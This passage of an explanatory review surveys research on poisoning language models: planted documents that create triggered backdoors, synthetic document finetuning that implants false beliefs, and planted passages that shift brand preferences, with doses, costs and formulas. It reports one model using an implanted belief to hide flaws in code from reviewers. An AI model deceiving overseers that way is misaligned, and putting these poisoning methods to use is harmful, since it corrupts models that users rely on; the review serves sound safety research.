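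Larger models generally learned more from the same data. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the harmful requests (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), the only one of the three with a trigger. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets by the end of training. Excluding that family after seeing the results weakens this evidence, though Bowen and colleagues reported both analyses.

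The researchers suggested that larger models might need fewer examples to learn any given thing. Another explanation they offered is that safety training might be easier to remove from larger models, which would have nothing to do with how much a model learns from a web page. Because every model trained on the same number of examples, the study could not show whether greater model size makes up for a larger corpus.

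Experiments on facts measure the gain from each example more directly. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into the training of two partly trained models. They recorded how much the log-probability of the correct answer rose after each encounter. The rise was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of earlier training than after 170 billion. That agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a quarter-trained model and an almost finished one learned the language switch from about the same number of planted batches. Chang, Park and colleagues did find a larger rise in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter model memorised inserted texts from fewer copies than a 1-billion-parameter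 model did.

So larger models probably do learn more from each document, but it is less clear that this explains the 250-document result. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean text without changing the model's size, the number of planted documents needed hardly changed. Dilution therefore had almost no effect in those runs for a larger model to offset. If dilution really has no effect, larger models should need fewer documents, because they learn more from each one. The smallest model did need the most, but the 2-billion-parameter model needed slightly fewer than the 7-billion and 13-billion ones, so the number did not fall steadily with size.

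### Repetition and forgetting

Facts behave differently from backdoors in one important respect, because the amount of other text in the corpus clearly matters. The reason seems to be forgetting. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a fact became more probable each time the model met it, then faded over the following steps. They measured R, the fraction of the gain that remained t steps after its peak, and found that it fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

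R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

Each doubling of the time since the last encounter therefore removes the same amount of the gain. The constant a sets the speed of forgetting. In the least-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.26 for the wording of passages repeated verbatim and 0.20 for passages paraphrased each time. Verbatim copies raised the probability more at first, but by the end of the run the paraphrases had about the same effect. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, the model learned more from each encounter but forgot faster, and the whole gain was estimated to vanish dozens of times sooner.

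From this, Chang and colleagues inferred a "learnability threshold". If the gap between two encounters with a fact is so long that the model loses what it gained from the first before the second, the gains never build up, and more training of the same kind won't help. They extrapolated this threshold from the forgetting curves and did not observe it directly. If the threshold exists, share would also matter, because the average gap between encounters is the size of the corpus divided by the number of encounters, so adding clean text lengthens it.

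This may be why the models in Wei and colleagues' study memorised less from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. The study also tested forgetting by changing when the texts appeared. A model trained on them only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on them throughout. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an algorithm that kept a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge of a set of invented facts at a target level during pretraining. The algorithm had to keep adding paraphrased texts, at between 100,000 and 800,000 tokens in every 2.1 billion. The gibberish experiment used 420,000 tokens in total, though these taught one behaviour rather than a collection of facts.

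A model can fail to learn facts repeated thousands of times if they are too diluted in other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after it had been trained on each one about 3,000 times. At shares above 30%, it began to learn them. Lu and Zhang's models needed no more than about 100 exposures, but those were about 10 million tokens apart, compared with about 170 million in Gu and colleagues' longest run. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of people, so spacing may explain only part of the difference in results.

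Gu and colleagues' own explanation is limited capacity. A small model cannot store everything, and it reduces its average loss most by storing what comes up often. A fact is worth storing only if it appears more often than some threshold frequency f, which falls as the number of parameters M rises:

f ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent α + 1 of about 1.28, and experiments with synthetic biographies gave 1.15.

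This leads to an inference that Gu and colleagues do not draw. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. If its corpus is also ten times as large, as in Chinchilla-optimal training, the number of appearances needed to learn a fact falls by only about 30%. So even if learning depends on a fact's share of the corpus, the number of appearances needed would stay nearly constant as model and corpus grow together. A rule based on share cannot fully explain the gibberish result, because doubling the corpus for a model of fixed size should then have doubled the number of documents needed, and that number did not double. But the rule may well hold for facts, in which case a small model trained on 40 times the usual amount of text would need 40 times as many appearances of each fact.

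The evidence on facts also shows a weakness in the toy model. Nothing in a corpus contradicts the biography of an invented person, so m is zero, yet dilution still makes the biography harder to learn. Share can therefore matter even when there are no contrary documents. In the gibberish experiment, however, the average gap between planted documents was about 48 million tokens for the smallest model and a billion for the largest, and there was little sign that the longer gap hindered learning. This may be because every planted document taught the same simple rule about a distinctive trigger, whereas a biography contains many separate details and resembles thousands of others. No experiment has isolated the effect of that difference.

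Obscure subjects may be harder to change than the toy model suggests. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave models further pretraining on updated information and found that the best predictor of whether they learned an update was how often its subject had appeared in the original pretraining. Performance on frequent subjects improved briefly and then declined, while the models learned little about rare subjects and never acquired some of them. If that holds more widely, a model may know too little about a subject with few competing documents to absorb anything new about it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's factual knowledge during pretraining and found that frequency alone did not determine what the model learned and forgot. It suggested that when a fact first appears and how documents refer to its subject also matter.

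### When clean data makes an implanted behaviour stronger

*Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, describes cases in which clean examples strengthened an implanted behaviour. Under the explanations above, clean text can only weaken planted documents or leave them unaffected. In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from one named user. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it.

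A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only on those 5,000 lists, never answered in German. The team then added number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. As the number of these added lists rose to 100,000, the share of replies to the named user that were in German increased from 0% to 72%. Replies to everyone else stayed in English.

Extra training does not explain the change. Training on only the 5,000 planted lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture received, still produced no German replies. Training on 20 times as many planted lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of replies. When the team fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, German replies peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists planted, and fell to zero when all of them were planted. Removing the names from every prompt also removed the effect.

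The effect also appears without hidden signals in numbers. In another test, the planted examples again targeted one named user, answering requests for a bird species with a name that has been obsolete since the nineteenth century. With 600 of these and no clean examples, the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of its replies to that user on other subjects. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current bird names raised that figure to 72%. Similarly, a small image classifier misread digits with a small white patch much more often after the team added correctly labelled digits without the patch to its training data.

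The proposed explanation is that every planted example contains both the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name), so these examples alone don't show which of them goes with German. The paper models this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It assumes that the task is a much more prominent feature than a single name, so attributing the trait to the task incurs a smaller penalty. The model would then not use German in an ordinary chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The paper compares this with Pavlovian conditioning. An animal that always encounters a light and a tone together before food may link the food mainly to the light, until it sees the light without food and links the food to the tone instead.

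In the regression, the fraction of the trait that appears in chats containing the trigger is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ is the number of planted examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one. The constants a and c express the penalties on the task and the trigger as equivalent numbers of examples without the trait. The team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 planted examples, L is then 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data have nothing in common with the planted task, q is zero and L stays at 3%.

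The formula also implies a minimum number of planted examples. Even with unlimited clean data, L cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ), which is 77% for 5,000 planted examples, 25% for 500 and 3% for 50. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait at about 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, while Google's Gemma 3 needed a few thousand in a dataset of 30,000. The share of planted examples predicted the results poorly, because the same share could produce frequent German replies in a large dataset and none in a small one.

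The regression is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for the decline when batches average less than one planted example, or for why 50,000 planted examples taught Gemma the trait without any clean data. The language-model experiments all used fine-tuning, on two fairly small models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. *SilentCall* somewhat supports the underlying idea, because its clean data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 misused the tool on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. However, those models didn't need the clean examples to learn the behaviour.

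### Why general damage follows the share

The power law that Halder and colleagues found describes a different quantity, the overall damage that corrupted text does to a model. It relates the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text, Δ, to the corrupted share of the training tokens, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and the count does not appear. In their theory, training minimises a weighted average of two losses:

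(1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on corrupted text

Doubling both kinds of text leaves this average unchanged, so only the share can matter.

Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional exponents of their trained models to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. A learner can protect itself by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but a strict limit discards useful signal and a loose one lets in more corruption. If the lost signal shrinks as L^−β when the limit L is raised, and the effect of corruption grows as L^γ, the best compromise gives the exponent a = 2β ÷ (β + γ), which can be a fraction. They prove this for simplified models and offer the link to language models as a hypothesis.

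A backdoor can be fully effective while Δ is almost zero, because ordinary test text does not contain the trigger. Δ averages over everything a model might read, so 250 documents have little effect on it compared with the rest of the corpus. The attack success rate measures only what the model does after the trigger, and the planted documents may be the only training documents that contain it.

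## Implanting a factual belief with synthetic documents

Far more training text conflicts with a false claim about baking than with a rare trigger. Many recipes call for an oven at 350°F (about 177°C), so a model that recommends 450°F (about 232°C) contradicts much of its training data. Researchers can still produce such a model by training it further on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the higher temperature as standard, a method called synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

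Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, proposed SDF as a tool for AI safety. A model with false beliefs about how to make a poison would give useless instructions even to someone who had tricked it into answering. Researchers can also give a model false beliefs about its own situation and watch how it behaves. The experiments measure how much text it takes to change a model's belief about a single fact and how thorough the change is. Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

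### From one description to 40,000 documents

SDF begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The cake version includes other bad advice, such as putting frozen butter in the batter. A language model extracts key facts from the description and lists the kinds of document that might naturally mention each one, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. It then plans, writes and revises many documents of each kind.

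The description is long because changing one fact can affect others. For example, if gravity weakened faster with distance, the length of a year might change. The description can settle such details in advance so that thousands of separately written documents don't contradict one another.

The researchers then train an assistant model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. They usually use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

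Implanting a belief does not seem to require machine-written text. Wang and colleagues compared real news articles about events that happened after the model's training data ended with synthetic documents about the same kind of event. The model learned about equally well from the same number of tokens of each.

### Twenty-four false claims in four grades

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran more demanding tests of SDF. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

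| Grade | Example of a false claim | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
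| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Wang and colleagues classed both the cake and gravity claims as egregious, although baking a cake in a very hot oven is much more plausible than a new law of physics.

The researchers mixed in ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up its new subject too often. Models trained only on synthetic documents tended to mention the implanted claim where it did not belong. One model, trained on false good news about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, cited the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this problem, as did opening every synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the researchers left out of the loss. The model could then learn to associate constant talk of the subject with the marker.

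Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that need less computation. Prompting states the claim in the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A language model wrote 20 persuasive versions for each claim, and the team used the most effective. Mechanistic editing calculates a direct change to the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as cakes to 350°F. Editing performed poorly on almost every test. Prompting passed some tests of belief and failed others, which helps show what each test measures.

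The tests cover three aspects of what the team calls belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the same way it represents true statements.

### Using the claim in other tasks

A model that had only memorised a sentence about oven temperatures could repeat it when asked, so the team tested the cake model on tasks where the claim mattered but the question never mentioned it. They asked it to write software for a smart oven and asked about safety procedures in commercial bakery kitchens. They also asked it to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run.

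Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The team discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that clearly favoured one claim.

Models trained with SDF mostly answered in line with the implanted claim, although this held less well for egregious claims in practical tasks. A model trained on the inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models gave the same false answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though the synthetic documents were all in English.

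Prompted models did about as well on these tasks, so a model can use a claim consistently just by following instructions. These results alone therefore can't show that SDF produces anything deeper.

The scores for events after the cutoff need particular caution, because the original model often favoured the false version too. The team chose newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. These tended to be surprising, so a model that had never seen the news would reasonably guess that they had not happened.

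### Keeping to the claim under challenge

The methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the implanted claim directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim. They also had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

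Prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged. Models trained with SDF generally maintained theirs, except for some of the egregious claims, and some argued back with details from the invented world. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. A model trained to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% attributed the narrow result to high turnout in conservative rural counties, and maintained this throughout the debate.

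Beliefs in egregious claims were more brittle. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. Wang and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their strictest test, they gave the model full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was more likely to be real. Scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

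A claim that fails this comparison can still affect the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a certain kind of comment. The model almost always identified this as false in the comparison test, but when instructed to hide flaws in its code, it sometimes used such comments to hide them. Researchers who used only the strictest tests would miss this effect, though they would overestimate how firmly the model believed the claim if they relied on the simplest ones.

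Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes, considered both temperatures and settled on the implanted 450°F. Models switched between the true and implanted claims partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time. But the tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model repeated itself, and current models can reason usefully for much longer. The team suspected that existing training gives models little practice in questioning what they already believe.

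To test whether SDF simply teaches a model to play along, the researchers told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models held up much better under the same instruction, so pretence does not explain their behaviour well.

### How the model represents the claim

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the form

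probability that the statement is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The term w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.

The team trained a probe on 200 simple statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims. For the claim about cakes, implanting succeeded if the probe classed a statement with 450°F as true and one with 350°F as false. SDF usually achieved both, except with the most egregious claims. Prompting did too, even though prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure, so this kind of probe is weak evidence of belief.

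In a stricter test, the team looked for any single direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 ordinary subjects that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting recently learned material.

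The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. For the ones it missed, the team found no linear difference between the falsehood and genuine knowledge. When the team left the implanted truths out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the earlier events, but still not all of them.

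The probe can flag a claim even if the model believes it. Part of the probe's signal came from activations associated with normality rather than surprise, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have picked up this quirk of style. The same quirk also made the implanted claim detectable in conversation, since the models often stated it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

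Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, examined activations with a different tool, which estimates which words a model's intermediate activations point towards, even if those words never appear in its answer. They counted how often the tool found words such as "false" and "incorrect" while a model processed a claim. In models trained with SDF, these words appeared for other false claims but seldom for the implanted one. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small model, but the result agrees with the evidence that SDF changes more than the wording of answers.

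### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief in the implanted claim typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, scores on direct questions were high for subtle falsehoods and for events before the cutoff. Beyond that, more documents still increased belief in egregious claims and improved scores on the test that compares full descriptions of both worlds. Because no number between 2,000 and 10,000 was tested, the point at which belief appears is uncertain by a factor of five.

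The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in results between claims on most tests. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale of 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor. A writer's sense of what sounds believable might also be a poor guide, though nobody tested that in these experiments.

Some of the documents can be repeats. When the team kept the amount of training constant but used fewer distinct documents, the model believed the more plausible claims just as strongly. But for the claim about code reviewers, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, each repeated about 20 times, lowered belief from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), a set of notes from the evaluation group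 Apollo Research, reports that three passes through a smaller collection often worked better than one pass through a larger one with the same total number of tokens. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than the number of distinct texts, at least for more plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues ran a small test to separate the effect of the number of synthetic documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They kept the number at 8,000 and added more ordinary web text. The implanted subject became less prominent in the model's activations, but the model's belief in the claim did not weaken. This resembles the result for backdoors, where extra clean text made little difference. However, planted text still made up a far larger share of these mixtures than any outsider could achieve in pretraining.

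Across several model families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. This fits the evidence that larger models learn more from each document. But every model here received the documents in brief fine-tuning, so the experiments can't show whether a larger model would still learn the claims if the documents made up a smaller share of a larger pretraining corpus.

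### What makes a document effective

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the model trained only on paraphrases of the original description. The lack of variety hardly affected its answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the claim elsewhere. Paraphrases may be enough to make a model state that cakes bake at 450°F, while recipes, repair manuals and interviews with bakers might help it infer what that implies for an oven's lifespan.

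Generating varied documents is harder than generating many of them. Højmark and Scheurer once found 439,000 mentions of a "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents, because the language model kept choosing the same name. They addressed this by listing patterns to avoid and adding random names to the instructions.

Slocum and colleagues also started with deliberately poor documents, which contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then improved one feature at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

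An error in the earlier study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the false world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the claim they were supposed to support. After the team fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Much of the original improvement had apparently come from removing those contradictions.

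The apparent authority of a source made little difference, although earlier research had suggested that models might learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and all three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear whether the loss of technical authority was responsible.

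These comparisons suggest that a model can learn a claim without a prestigious publisher behind it when the supporting documents are numerous and consistent. They vary the source but keep the message the same, and nearly all the documents in a set agree, so they do not show that a model would ignore authority if a medical journal contradicted a thousand anonymous blogs.

### Documents that carry a warning

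Even an explicit warning may not stop a model from learning a false claim. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that it was false and that someone had added it to the training data to mislead the model. In a longer version, they also identified the false statements. These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A heading with the words "a fake document from Makebelievistan" worked no better.

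When asked, the model readily classified the labelled documents as untrustworthy and rated many of the unlabelled ones as obviously machine-written. Training still adjusted its weights to predict the text, because the loss does not directly penalise learning from a source that the model would classify as unreliable if asked.

Teaching a model about SDF first did not weaken the implanted beliefs either. Before applying SDF, the team trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post by Wang and colleagues, with details of the test claims removed.

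Presenting a false claim as role-play in example conversations was the only method that completely prevented belief. The conversations opened with instructions telling the model to pretend the claim was true. When the researchers removed the instructions after training, the model no longer asserted the claim. They attribute this to the training having changed how the model plays a role, but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents weakened beliefs but did not prevent them all.

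These experiments did not test rebuttals, though. Below the warning label, each test document still supported the false claim. A fact-checking article would normally give the correct temperature and explain the mistake.

### How far the belief spreads

An implanted claim can affect reasoning about distant subjects, as the gravity example shows, but it often fails to affect behaviour where it should. Højmark and Scheurer report that their models frequently recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it during a task. A general statement about what European regulators prefer might not influence a model rewriting a particular piece of software. Documents about the same kind of software worked better. In some experiments, they also dropped the ordinary web pages and the opening marker so that the model would bring up the subject more often.

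*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar limit with broader subjects. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but did not change its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. In a separate experiment, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did influence a practical task. Implanting information about a subject may therefore be a weak way to change what a model does about it.

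SDF can also have unintended effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including well-known fictional places and names the researchers had made up. Models trained with SDF on a single false claim were worse than the original model at telling real things from invented ones. This might be because they were trained on thousands of documents that present fictional people and studies as real, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

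Evidence is mixed on whether implanting a belief this way reduces a model's general ability. Wang and colleagues found no substantial loss in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B. Højmark and Scheurer found lower scores on tests of instruction-following and knowledge. In one OpenAI model, they also found that between 2% and 10% of answers trailed off into nonsense or text resembling web pages. Planted web pages are less likely to cause such losses, because they would make up a tiny part of pretraining and the usual post-training would follow.

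### Whether these doses are small

Even the largest of these doses is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. The table lists them alongside the gibberish backdoor and gives each as a share of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix.

| Experiment | Documents | Total tokens | Equivalent share of the Olmo 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 | 0.42 million | 0.000007% |
| SDF, where belief may begin to appear | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.00002% |
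| SDF, high belief in plausible claims | 10,000 | 5 million | 0.00008% |
| SDF, standard dose of Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 | 20 million | 0.0003% |
| SDF, standard dose of Højmark and Scheurer | 9,600 | 20.5 million | 0.0003% |

Producing this much text is also cheap. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating 40,000 documents for each claim. But 10,000 documents is 40 times the number that produced the gibberish backdoor, and if each published page had a 1% chance of being included in a corpus, it would take a million pages to get that many in.

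In a more recent study, Sutradhar and Roger used only 200 to 500 documents per false fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary SDF models in the same study, but they were teaching a different skill. They placed a statement of the relevant false fact before each training document so that the model would learn to believe whatever such a statement contained. They then tested it by putting a new false fact in the prompt, one that none of its training documents covered.

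The number of different facts mattered most. On simple questions, the original model treated the stated fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts, with 100 documents for each, that rose to 65%, and with 10,000 facts it reached 86%. Adding documents about the same facts helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

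The main version of this model trained on nearly half a million documents about 1,025 facts. Its beliefs were also weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user disputed them, and they depended on someone stating the fact in the prompt. We can therefore infer little from the figure of a few hundred documents about how many web pages it would take to change what a model believes about cakes.

The learning rate again made a difference. At the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, models believed a false fact only when the prompt stated it. Models trained on the same documents at two higher rates began to assert false facts without the prompt.

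Timing is another reason not to apply the SDF numbers directly to pretraining. In the runs by Slocum and colleagues, each batch held eight documents, and on average about four of them supported the implanted claim. Scattered evenly through the Olmo 3 corpus, 10,000 supporting documents would arrive about 590 million tokens apart, or roughly one every 150 batches. At that spacing, the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured might erase the gain from one document before the next arrived, although the simpler gibberish backdoor survived even longer gaps.

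SDF also usually comes last, after the model has been trained as an assistant. Wang and colleagues found that further training on mathematical reasoning left implanted beliefs intact, which suggests that the beliefs don't disappear as soon as the model is trained on something else. But the effect of a web page in a pretraining corpus would have to last through much more training than that.

The greatest difference between SDF and pretraining may be the amount of competing text. The ordinary web pages mixed into an SDF run seldom mention cakes, so almost nothing in the run contradicts the planted temperature. In pretraining, new recipes calling for 350°F would keep appearing between the planted documents.

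## Changing a preference or a claim that other documents dispute

People who publish text to influence a model usually write about subjects that others also cover, such as a product, a vaccine or a government. The training data then also includes reviews, medical papers and news reports that may contradict them. Few pretraining experiments have tested planted text alongside documents that dispute it, and the most detailed one concerns a mild dispute over which of two brands is better.

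### Three pairs of rival brands

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over its rival. They used three pairs from the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these in the training data, repeated as often as needed to reach the dose, and kept the other 20 for testing.

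The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of those tokens. To measure a preference, the team compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the two companies' names swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model favoured the promoted company, so 50% means no preference.

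Models trained only on clean text scored between 52% and 55%, which is close to indifference. Planted text raised the score by 3.0 to 20.7 points across all model sizes and doses. At the highest dose, the shift was about 20 points for every model size. At the lowest dose, the shift grew steadily with size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, although the share of planted text was the same.

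### The same results by number of planted tokens

One reason for that growth may be that the larger models simply met more planted text. Graf and colleagues give the dose only as a share, but the number of planted tokens follows from the size of each model:

planted tokens ≈ 40 × parameters × share

A share of 0.001% is therefore about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The table sorts all 15 results by this recalculated dose.

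| Planted tokens (approximate) | Model (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Shift towards the promoted company (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
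| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 |
| 52.0 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The shift rises almost steadily with the number of planted tokens until it levels off at a few million. The clearest comparison is between the models with 65 million and 709 million parameters. With 260,000 and 284,000 planted tokens respectively, their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model trained on 11 times as much text and its share of planted text was a tenth as large. Their shifts were about as close with ten times as many planted tokens. Other comparisons show a looser match. At around half a million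 planted tokens, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points and the largest model by only 11.

So the count seems to matter for preferences too, and it predicts these results better than the share does. The 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish held about 420,000 tokens, and doses near that size moved these models roughly 10 to 15 points.

But the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Whenever the number rose at a fixed share, the model was larger too. Ruling out an effect of model size would require runs like those in which Souly and colleagues varied only the amount of clean text.

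Most of the tokens also come from repeating the same 40 texts. The question-and-answer passages averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 26,000 tokens are about 500 passages, with each text appearing about 13 times. At the top of the range, each text would have appeared some 26,000 times. If each copy were on its own page, a developer who removed duplicates would probably delete most of them. The repetition may also help explain why the shift stopped growing, since 40 short texts can teach the model only a limited amount about 20 questions it has never seen.

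A bigger limitation for studying disputed claims is that few documents disputed these. Many web pages mention Boeing or Pfizer, but relatively few compare either with its main rival, and the clean models' near-even scores suggest that any comparisons in the corpus roughly balanced out. Under the n ÷ (n + m) toy model, a few passages could create a preference in such a case, but reversing a strong existing preference would take many more.

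### What remained after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on clean example conversations, as developers do to turn a model into an assistant. Most of the preference disappeared, especially in the larger models.

| Model (parameters) | Shift left after fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
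| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

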